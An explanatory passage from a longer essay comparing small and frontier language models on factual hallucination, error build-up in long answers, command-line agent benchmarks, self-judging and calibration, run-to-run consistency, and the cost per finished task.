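Short questions don't show what kind of mistake a model makes. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to describe a person, place, work or organisation, drawn at random from Wikidata, in about 200 words and to include three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. A program first compared the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description to check whether it was about the right subject. If it was, a second check looked for each of the three facts and counted a missing one as wrong.

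Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check in about 55% of the answers they attempted, and the larger closed models in about 12%. The rate of wrong details fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Small models often described the wrong subject, while large ones usually had the right subject but got details wrong. Wrong details may be harder for a reader to notice. About 40% of the answers from the more capable models contained exactly one wrong fact.

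The individual results, all percentages, are less tidy than the averages:

| Model | Parameters | Declined | Wrong subject | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 31.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9B | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 20B | 55.9 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 6.4 | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72B | 3.3 | 55.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | about 0.7T | 5.7 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
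| DeepSeek R1 | about 0.7T | 2.1 | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | Undisclosed | 49.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |

Reasoning training made almost no difference to either kind of error, judging by DeepSeek's V3 and R1. This fits Li's finding that reasoning usually adds little to recall. Of the Llama and Qwen models with around 70 billion parameters, Qwen misidentified the subject twice as often. Training data evidently matters as well as how much a model can store.

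GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini each declined about half of the questions. GPT-5 mini's answers nearly always described the right subject, but half of GPT-oss-20b's described the wrong one. GPT-oss-20b had therefore not declined most of the questions it was unable to answer.

These error rates are approximate. The first check measures how similar two texts are, and it agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. A small model that writes vaguely about the right subject could fail it. Such failures are unlikely to explain a gap between 55% and 12%, but they could explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

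### Errors that build up in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026) claims in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that "bigger language models are less reliable," which seems to contradict all this. He had eleven open models from three families write long factual answers and checked each claim in them. He then estimated the share of false claims at the start of an answer and how much that share grew by the end. The table shows his results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family on LongFact++, one of three benchmarks. The column for the end of the answer is calculated from the two before it.

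| Model | False claims at the start | Relative increase | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | about 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | about 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | about 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | about 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | about 28% |

The relative increase is about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. Much of this difference is due to the starting rates, since a low rate can double more easily than a high one, and a rate of 63% can't double. In percentage points, the increase is 9 for the smallest model, peaks at 23 for the 4B model and is 17 for the largest. At the end of a long answer, the 32B model still makes fewer false claims than any of the others, and does about as well as the 4B model does at the start.

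On the other two benchmarks, the 32B model had a slightly lower overall share of supported claims than the 14B model. That is better evidence for Chakrabarti's claim, though both models did far better than the smallest ones. His largest model has 32 billion parameters, so "bigger" here means the upper end of what people usually call small, and he did not test whether the pattern continues up to frontier size.

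The study is more convincing on how errors spread within an answer. A false claim becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes the next claim more likely to be false. In the 0.6B model, a claim was false 1.08 times as often after a false claim as after a true one, and in the 8B model the ratio was 1.71. Over the same range, the share of claims that were false after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. Larger models therefore start making errors less often, but after a false claim, their next claim is considerably more likely to be false than usual.

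Chakrabarti explains this by comparing a model's probability for each possible next token with that of a stronger model, which he calls the oracle:

δ = log p(model) − log p(oracle)

If δ is averaged over the tokens that the model might pick, its mean square splits into two parts:

mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which Chakrabarti treats as the knowledge gap. The variance, which he calls risk, measures how unevenly they disagree. As Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both parts shrank, but the knowledge gap shrank faster, so the variance rose from 31% to 49% of the total. After a false claim, the model's own uncertainty returned to normal within about a token, while the variance took several tokens to settle. The variance can't be calculated from the model's own probabilities alone, because it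 also depends on the oracle.

He then intervened while the models were writing. Wherever a model and the oracle diverged sharply, he made tokens with unusual disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This removed 35–74% of the later false claims in six models. The parameters had not changed, so some of those errors did not come from a simple lack of capacity. But the oracle's probabilities determined which tokens became less likely, so some of its knowledge may have reached the smaller model. The method is also not a practical fix for a small model, because it needs a stronger one running beside it.

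The same experiments also showed a weakness in semantic entropy, an error-detection method that samples several answers and flags a claim when their meanings differ. In four Qwen3 models, its signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and the later ones were nearly four times as common.

### Whether search can replace stored facts

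A small model can look up obscure facts instead of storing them, though none of these benchmarks allows it to. With a good search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model doesn't have to store a museum's founding year. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval, where a system finds relevant text and gives it to the model, succeeded on unpopular facts where models' own memory failed.

A model that can search still has to know when to do so, unless the system searches for every question, which takes time and money. Suppose that a system searches only when the model hasn't given a definite answer, and that the search always succeeds. On the 2025 figures above, Claude 4.5 Haiku would go from 16% correct to 78%, but GPT-5 would go only from 39% to 51%, because it had given false answers to most of the other questions. Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious models with little knowledge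 for work with tools for the same reason. The benefit depends on that caution, though. In Li's three most obscure tiers, Google's smaller Gemma models gave false answers to 89–97% of the questions they didn't get right, so this system would rarely search when they needed it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model also needs stored knowledge to search efficiently, since it will write a poor query if it doesn't recognise an acronym or the context of a question. They illustrate this with one chat example and no measurements. The *KGHaluBench* results make it plausible, because a model that mistakes one subject for another could easily search for the wrong one. However, every *KGHaluBench* question already included the right name, which a model could copy into a search box without knowing anything about the subject. Small models would probably have more trouble with questions that describe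 a subject without naming it.

Finally, the model has to read what it finds and use it properly, and narrow training may weaken this ability. In Boizard and colleagues' study, small student models that learned to reason from mathematics alone did much worse than their general-purpose counterparts on tasks such as answering questions about a passage. VibeThinker-3B was trained more broadly but not to call tools, so another program would have to run its searches.

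It is therefore still unclear how much of the gap search would close, and these benchmarks can't settle the question because they test models without search. A direct test would give a small and a large model the same search engine and the same obscure questions, and record how often each one searched, found the right page and answered correctly.

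## Small and frontier agents on command-line tasks

Besides searching, a model with access to a computer's command line can install software, edit files, run programs and read the error messages. A model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last is called an agent. A program called a harness passes the agent's commands to the computer and returns the output. One task can take dozens of commands, so an agent has many chances to make mistakes and some chances to notice and recover from them.

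*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) examines why small models do worse than frontier models on command-line tasks. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, compared two 9-billion-parameter models with GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. The small models were Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers measured whether each model could reach a correct solution, recognise one among several attempts, and predict its own success before starting.

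The comparison used two automatically marked benchmarks. TBLite, the easier one, has 100 tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89, only four of which count as easy. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, this version fixes 28 faulty tasks from version 2.0, including some whose instructions did not match their tests.

### One task, 32 attempts

Each model attempted every task 32 times, with a fresh copy of the environment each time. On a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task called mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once and GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. The usual estimator for pass@k then gives:

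- Qwen3.5-9B: pass@1 = 1/32 ≈ 3%, pass@8 = 8/32 = 25%, pass@32 = 100%
- GLM-5.2: pass@1 = 29/32 ≈ 91%, pass@4 = 100% (it failed only three times, so any four attempts include a success)

The last figure for Qwen3.5-9B is on the high side. If its true chance of success is 1 in 32, a new set of 32 attempts would include a success only about 64% of the time. But this should roughly balance out over a whole benchmark, because the model will also have failed by bad luck on some tasks it can occasionally solve.

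A user still has to find the correct attempt. In best-of-k selection, a model reads the log of each of k attempts and scores it from 0 to 1, and the highest-scoring attempt becomes the answer. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B judged the same 32 attempts at mlflow-register, all made by Qwen3.5-9B. Only one had passed, and GLM-5.2 always chose it. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 as successes and chose correctly 3% of the time, no better than picking at random.

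Before the attempts, Qwen3.5-9B had put its chance of success at 18% and GLM-5.2 had put its own at 96%. The Brier score measures how good such predictions are. For each attempt, it takes the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better:

- Qwen3.5-9B: (31 × 0.18² + 1 × 0.82²) / 32 ≈ 0.05
- GLM-5.2: (29 × 0.04² + 3 × 0.96²) / 32 ≈ 0.09

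The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, has the better (lower) Brier score even though its prediction was further from its actual success rate. The Brier score also rises when outcomes vary between attempts, because a single prediction cannot match them all. Qwen3.5-9B failed almost every time, so this variation added little to its score.

Overconfidence is clearer on another task, token-auth-websocket. Both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task 26 times out of 32, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. Their Brier scores were about 0.16 and 0.77, respectively.

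### What more attempts can fix

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The paper plots GLM-5.2's 32-attempt result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but does not state the figure.

| Model | TBLite, one attempt | TBLite, 32 attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.1, one attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 85.0 | 21.6 | 56.2 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 84.0 | 31.5 | 61.8 |
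| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 62.3 | – |

On TBLite, GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B shrinks from 17.7 points to 8.0, so many of the small model's failures were on tasks it could solve but didn't solve every time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is harder, Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to match what GLM-5.2 did in one. About 56% of each small model's failed attempts on that benchmark were at tasks it never solved, compared with 26% for Qwen3.5-9B and 36% for Tmax-9B on TBLite.

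The two small models differ only in training, and the extra training mainly improved reliability. On TBLite, it raised the one-attempt score by 13 points but did not change the 32-attempt score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, the number of tasks solved at least once rose from 50 to 55.

That training still depended on larger models. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, describe how they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write thousands of practice tasks, each with its own automatic check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed them and found that 76.4% of the checks were too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% of the tasks gave away the answer. After repairs, 13,565 tasks remained. The model practised on them for one to two days on eight machines, with rewards based only on the final result. (The team reports that tasks written by the model being trained also brought strong gains.)

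In the team's own tests, training raised the score from 49.4% to 65.6% on TBLite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The TBLite scores are 7 to 11 points higher than those of Suvarna and colleagues, but the gains are similar. Ivison and colleagues note that the service hosting the test environments can also affect scores, because slow software installation causes more attempts to time out.

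To see whether small models fail in different ways, Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 classify a sample of failed attempts. All three models often repeated steps when nothing had changed, disobeyed the task's instructions or checked their work poorly. The small models made each of these mistakes more often than GLM-5.2.

### Recognising a correct solution

To compare the models as judges, Suvarna and colleagues gave all three the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. The table shows how often each model chose a correct attempt. The gap recovered is the judge's improvement over random choice, as a share of the improvement a perfect judge would make.

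| Judge | TBLite, correct | Terminal-Bench 2.1, correct | TBLite, gap recovered | Terminal-Bench 2.1, gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

Tmax-9B was much better than Qwen3.5-9B at doing the tasks but barely better at judging others' work. Its training rewarded only the final results of its own work, which provided little incentive to improve at judging.

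GLM-5.2 was also the best judge of attempts by the other two models, but its advantage varied widely. When judging Tmax-9B's attempts on TBLite, GLM-5.2 recovered 72% of the gap and Tmax-9B itself recovered 23%. For Tmax-9B's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 recovered 52% and Tmax-9B recovered 44%.

From these shares we can estimate what a user would get by running Tmax-9B 32 times and letting it pick its own best attempt. On TBLite the result is about 62% correct, which is still below the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 achieves in a single attempt. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, it rises to about 76%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two estimates are about 45% and 47%, and both are well short of GLM-5.2's one-attempt score of 62.3%. Repeated attempts are thus much less useful to a small model that has to check its own work. (VibeThinker-3B's claim-level checking has the same weakness, since the model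 judges its own claims.)

In practice an agent may be able to do better than the judges in this experiment, which read only a text log and could not run anything. They did not see the private reasoning behind the commands, and the researchers cut the middle out of long logs to keep them within 48,000 tokens on TBLite and 128,000 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A judge that could open the finished files and write its own tests would have better evidence. Suvarna and colleagues suggest trying this, but it's unclear whether it would narrow the gap, because writing good tests also takes skill.

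### Confidence before acting

A model that could predict which tasks it would fail could pass them to a larger model and avoid the wasted attempts. Suvarna and colleagues therefore asked each model to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone, and averaged five predictions per task.

All three models were overconfident. On TBLite, the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the differences were 15, 24 and 41 points.

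The models' overconfidence varied mainly because their success rates did. Adding the TBLite overconfidence figures to the success rates gives average predictions of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. These predictions were within nine points of each other, while the success rates differed by up to 31 points. Training on command-line tasks lowered the small model's predictions by only about three points, so its overconfidence fell mainly because it solved more tasks.

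The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than either small model did. GLM-5.2 would have done slightly better by always predicting its average success rate of about 73%, although it couldn't have known that rate in advance. None of the three models' predictions looks like a good basis for deciding which tasks to hand over.

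Larger models can also be poor at assessing their own success. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 closed models how confident they were after finishing a task, when they had much more information. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, most models' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

### Which frontier, and which harness

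GLM-5.2 is a strong open model, but the best closed models are well ahead of it. GPT-6 Astra scores 87.4% on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.3% for the same model with a different harness, and 87.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 solved 5.1% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4%.

On one attempt at Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B is about 31 points behind GLM-5.2 and about 56 behind the best model. Suvarna and colleagues sensibly chose an open model so that they could run everything under the same conditions. But with only one large model in the study, we can't tell how much of GLM-5.2's better judging comes from its size and how much from its training. We also can't tell from the results how well the best closed models would judge attempts or predict their own success.

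The choice of harness also changes the size of the gap. The paper compares four harnesses on TBLite, with three runs each (all figures are percentages except the last column, which is in points):

| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 43.0 | 57.7 | 75.8 | 18.1 |
| vanillux2agent | 43.1 | 55.1 | 79.7 | 24.6 |
| OpenHands | 25.0 | 49.5 | 72.8 | 23.3 |
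| Terminus 2 | 40.1 | 47.1 | 84.2 | 37.1 |

Terminus 2 was the best harness for GLM-5.2 and the worst for Tmax-9B. Ivison and colleagues also found it brittle with small models, because the agent has to send raw keystrokes to the terminal. Some of the gap between small and large models on a typical leaderboard could therefore reflect difficulty with the interface. The harness also affects the scores of large closed models. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2, while Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% with Anthropic's and 80.4% with Terminus 2.

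The paper also gives two different scores for GLM-5.2 on TBLite with vanillux2agent, a harness designed for small models, and doesn't explain the difference. The main experiments report 72.8% on one attempt, while the harness comparison reports 79.7% with vanillux2agent and 72.8% with OpenHands. The three-run figure has a margin of about four points, so chance could account for part of the difference. If 79.7% is closer to the truth, GLM-5.2's lead on one attempt is about 25 points instead of 18.

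### Why long tasks magnify small differences

If a model has the same probability p of getting each step of a task right, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing a task of t steps is pᵗ. That chance falls to one half at ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
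| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Two models that score 99% and 99.9% on short questions look almost equal, but if those scores were their accuracy on each step of a 100-step task, the second would finish it more than twice as often. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short benchmarks understate the value of a better model. The paper presents the calculation only as an illustration, and also tests how models behave over many steps.

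Sinha and colleagues used a test that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn, it receives one of those words and adds the word's number to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without written reasoning.

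Every model except the two 4B ones was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Size therefore helps with more than storing facts or solving harder problems. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

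The success rate evidently was not constant. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's own errors were causing more errors, so they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did. With a fully correct record, models of over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so size largely solved the problem of keeping track of a long text. But it didn't stop past errors from causing new ones. Chakrabarti found a similar pattern in long factual answers, where one false claim made another more likely.

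Reasoning before answering did help the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the record. Or the benefit may come from removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the record, which makes the model work out each turn afresh. Ivison and colleagues instead kept the earlier reasoning for Tmax-9B, because other work had found that this helps agents. The best choice may depend on how much a task relies on earlier turns.

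Other remedies were weaker. Asking the models to recheck their totals helped Gemma at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. A majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked well, but only because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs.

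Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four, while R1 managed over 100, another large gain from reasoning training with no change in size. Among closed models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

Adding numbers is much simpler than repairing a server, where an agent has many possible actions and an error message may prompt it to undo a mistake. To check whether the effect also occurs in realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts that another team had collected from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that agents repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. This is a rough count by hand, but it fits with the repeated steps that Suvarna and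 colleagues found in all three of their models.

### Same task, different result

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent from one run to the next as larger ones. They ran each of their 15 models five times on every task in GAIA, which involves web research and file handling, and on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. They used product tier to compare model sizes.

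For each task, they took the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculated:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the others, and 0.04 if two do. The measure is easy to misread because a model that fails consistently also scores high. For each model's 32 attempts at mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B gets a consistency of 0.88 with 31 failures, while GLM-5.2 gets only 0.66 with 29 successes.

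Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a problem. Some of the difference may instead come from small models consistently failing the same tasks. The paper gives a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. It also reports that calibration, safety and robustness to rephrased requests generally improve with size, so higher consistency does not make the smaller models more reliable overall.

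Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at errors alone, which avoids counting reliable failure as a strength. They divided a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs across attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share due to variance:

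error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.15 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. The large model's error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 37.5% for the small one, but its answers vary less.

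Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice knowledge questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The trend is weak evidence that frontier models are less consistent than small ones, because the largest model tested is small by current standards.

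The effect of length was stronger. Error-incoherence increased with the amount of reasoning in every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and on coding tasks it increased with the number of actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain some of the increase. But error-incoherence was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

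Averaging several attempts reduces this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. An agent can use this method only if it can start each attempt from the same point. The benchmarks supply a fresh environment every time, but on a working server, the first attempt may have deleted files the second one needs.

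## The cost of the same work

Running a small model 32 times and using another model to pick the best attempt takes far more computation than running it once. A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low price for finished work, which also depends on how many input and output tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds.

### What one token costs

To produce a token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two floating-point operations per active parameter. Attention, the part of the network that relates a new token to earlier ones, adds more work as the text grows. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, count the multiply-and-add steps per token as

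N = P + 2 × layers × heads × head size × text length

P is the number of active parameters, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within each layer. For Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 tokens of text, the parameters account for 1.72 billion steps and attention for 1.88 billion. The rule of two operations per parameter therefore leaves out more than half of the arithmetic at this length, but only about 6% at 1,000 tokens.

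Memory depends on total parameters. The table applies both rules to four open models, leaving out attention and assuming one byte per parameter. The table's size for Inkling Small, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Thinking Machines, comes from The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory |
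|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 3B | 6 billion | 3 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | 54 billion | 27 GB |
| Inkling Small | 276B | 12B | 24 billion | 276 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 208 billion | 2,800 GB |

Qwen3.8-27B uses more than twice as much arithmetic per token as Inkling Small, although Inkling Small is ten times its size. Which is cheaper to run depends on whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck.

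When a small model has few users, arithmetic uses very little of the energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Qwen3-1.7B on one Nvidia B300 chip and found that arithmetic took less than 0.3% of the energy. The rest went to fetching parameters and stored text from memory, and to software overhead, which they put at more than a millisecond per token however small the model is. Shrinking an already small model therefore saves less than the reduction in parameters suggests.

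Operators spread these costs by processing several users' requests together, which is called batching. With one user, the B300 generated 445 tokens per second. With sixteen, it generated 2,346 in total, but each user waited three times as long for each token. Assuming the chip costs $5 an hour, a million tokens cost about $3.12 with one user and $0.59 with sixteen. The higher figure is about two-fifths of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 output, even though the model tested has under two billion parameters. A company that runs its own small model for a few employees pays for a chip it barely uses, while a large provider can keep its chips busy.

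(Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a rival chip, so they have a reason to make the B300 look wasteful. They estimate that careful tuning of the B300's software would roughly halve their own design's advantage.)

### From tokens to finished tasks

Suppose a user can tell when an attempt has failed, and reruns the model until it succeeds. The expected cost is then

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

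Dividing by the success rate accounts for repeated attempts. A model that succeeds with probability s on each independent attempt needs an average of 1/s attempts to succeed, or four at a 25% success rate. The figures below are invented to show that either model can be cheaper.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task, small model | $0.30 | 3,000 | 90% | $0.001 |
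| Routine task, large model | $3.00 | 2,000 | 98% | $0.006 |
| Hard task, small model | $0.30 | 200,000 | 20% | $0.30 |
| Hard task, large model | $3.00 | 50,000 | 80% | $0.19 |

The small model is about six times cheaper on the routine task. On the hard task, it writes four times as many tokens as the frontier model and succeeds a quarter as often, so it uses sixteen times as many tokens per success. Even at a tenth of the price per token, it costs more per success.

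The formula underestimates the number of attempts needed when a model's success rate varies from task to task. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per task. The true average is about 5.6, because each of the harder tasks takes ten attempts on average. Retries don't help on tasks that a model can never do. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at about 44% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and a user would have had to give up on those or pay for a larger model as well.

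Unnoticed failures are a bigger problem. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tested routers, programs that choose a model for each request, on 100 simulated customer-service sessions. A cheap small model succeeded 54.3% of the time and a mid-priced one 81.0%. The LiteLLM router did only as well as the cheap model and cost about $0.0047 per outcome. The Aurelio router, which nearly always picked the mid-priced model, succeeded 81.3% of the time and cost about $0.2555 per outcome.

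By the formula, a success costs less than one cent with LiteLLM and 31 cents with Aurelio. But a company can't rerun a conversation with a customer whose refund has gone wrong, and it may not know that anything went wrong. Aurelio costs an extra 25 cents per conversation and avoids 27 failures in every hundred, so each avoided failure costs about 93 cents. If a failed conversation costs the company more than that in complaints, corrections or lost business, Aurelio is cheaper overall.

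Agents need one more correction, because providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. An agent typically rereads its instructions and the whole conversation at every step. If each of n steps adds m tokens, the total input is

m × n(n + 1) / 2

If a model rereads all the earlier text at each step, twenty steps of 2,000 tokens come to 420,000 input tokens, and forty steps come to 1.64 million. Doubling the steps therefore nearly quadruples the input. Providers often discount text they have recently processed, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites data from the cost-tracking company Vantage in which input makes up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. An estimate based only on the length of a model's answers would leave out most of the cost.

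### Cheap tokens and long answers

Inkling Small shows that a smaller model can lose little quality and that token counts can differ widely. Thinking Machines released it in July 2026 as a companion to the larger Inkling. It has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but scored 40 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, one point below Inkling. According to The Decoder, it did slightly better than Inkling on GPQA Diamond (89% against 87%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (32% against 30%).

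Inkling Small was behind on factual knowledge and agent tasks, though. Li's results would predict the gap in factual knowledge, since on his fitted line, cutting a model to a third of its size lowers recall by about 7.6 points. The gap on agent tasks matters more for cost, because agents use so many tokens. The one-point overall gap is little help in choosing a model for agent work, because it averages tests where Inkling Small is ahead with tests where it is behind.

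Inkling Small wrote an average of 24,000 output tokens per task, compared with 45,000 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 78,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. For all three to cost the same per task, V4 Flash's price per output token would have to be about half of Inkling Small's, and GPT-5.4 mini's less than a third. V4 Flash has almost the same number of parameters as Inkling Small, so size can't explain why it writes nearly twice as much.

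In mid-2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open reasoning models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple factual questions. Reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on questions such as what the capital of Australia is. On these simple questions, the extra tokens often offset the open models' lower prices. The differences were smaller on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, so price per token mattered more.

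OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an exception among the open models. On a competition problem about apple trees, it used an average of 268 reasoning tokens, while an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 used 3,104. Both reached the right answer. DeepSeek's model wrote in full sentences and kept rechecking its result, while gpt-oss-120b wrote short notes and checked once or twice. The test set had only five factual questions and six mathematics problems, and all the models are now old. But a nearly twelvefold difference on one problem shows that list prices alone don't determine which model is cheaper.

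In agent work, a weaker model can also take more steps. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, armincat blog, 2026) describes a randomised test at Funnel, whose internal agent answers questions about the company's business data. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call and Claude Opus 4.8 took 18.1, but GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer overall. If each call added the same amount of text, GLM would have processed almost three times as many input tokens, because each call includes the text from earlier calls.

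In one run, GLM repeated a database query 254 times. In one of its two long loops, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows. Catovic puts much of the blame on Funnel's own software, which had unclear tools and whose saved instructions named nonexistent tables. Opus worked around most of these faults. GLM-5.2 is a large model, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of size, but Catovic adds that Qwen3.8-27B used tools twice as heavily as GLM.

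Long failures can make the smaller model more expensive than the larger one. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) compared the cost of running a small and a large model on the same tasks in three benchmarks. The small model often cost more because it kept working without making progress.

The harness can affect cost as much as the model does. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports on a study from Berkeley's Sky Lab that tested 21 combinations of model and harness. Success rates barely differed, but costs varied by up to a factor of five. Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses, but Anthropic's Claude Code cost twice as much as a bare open-source harness, partly because its first request contained ten times as much text. A small model could easily lose its price advantage over a large model that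 runs in a cheaper harness.

### A banking agent at 7% of the cost

Some of a small model's failures come from instructions written for a larger model. Rahul Nambiar tested this on a banking benchmark in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (2026). He started from the premise that the same prompt can leave different models open to different failures, so he adapted the instructions to each model. In one configuration, he also sent difficult situations to a larger model.

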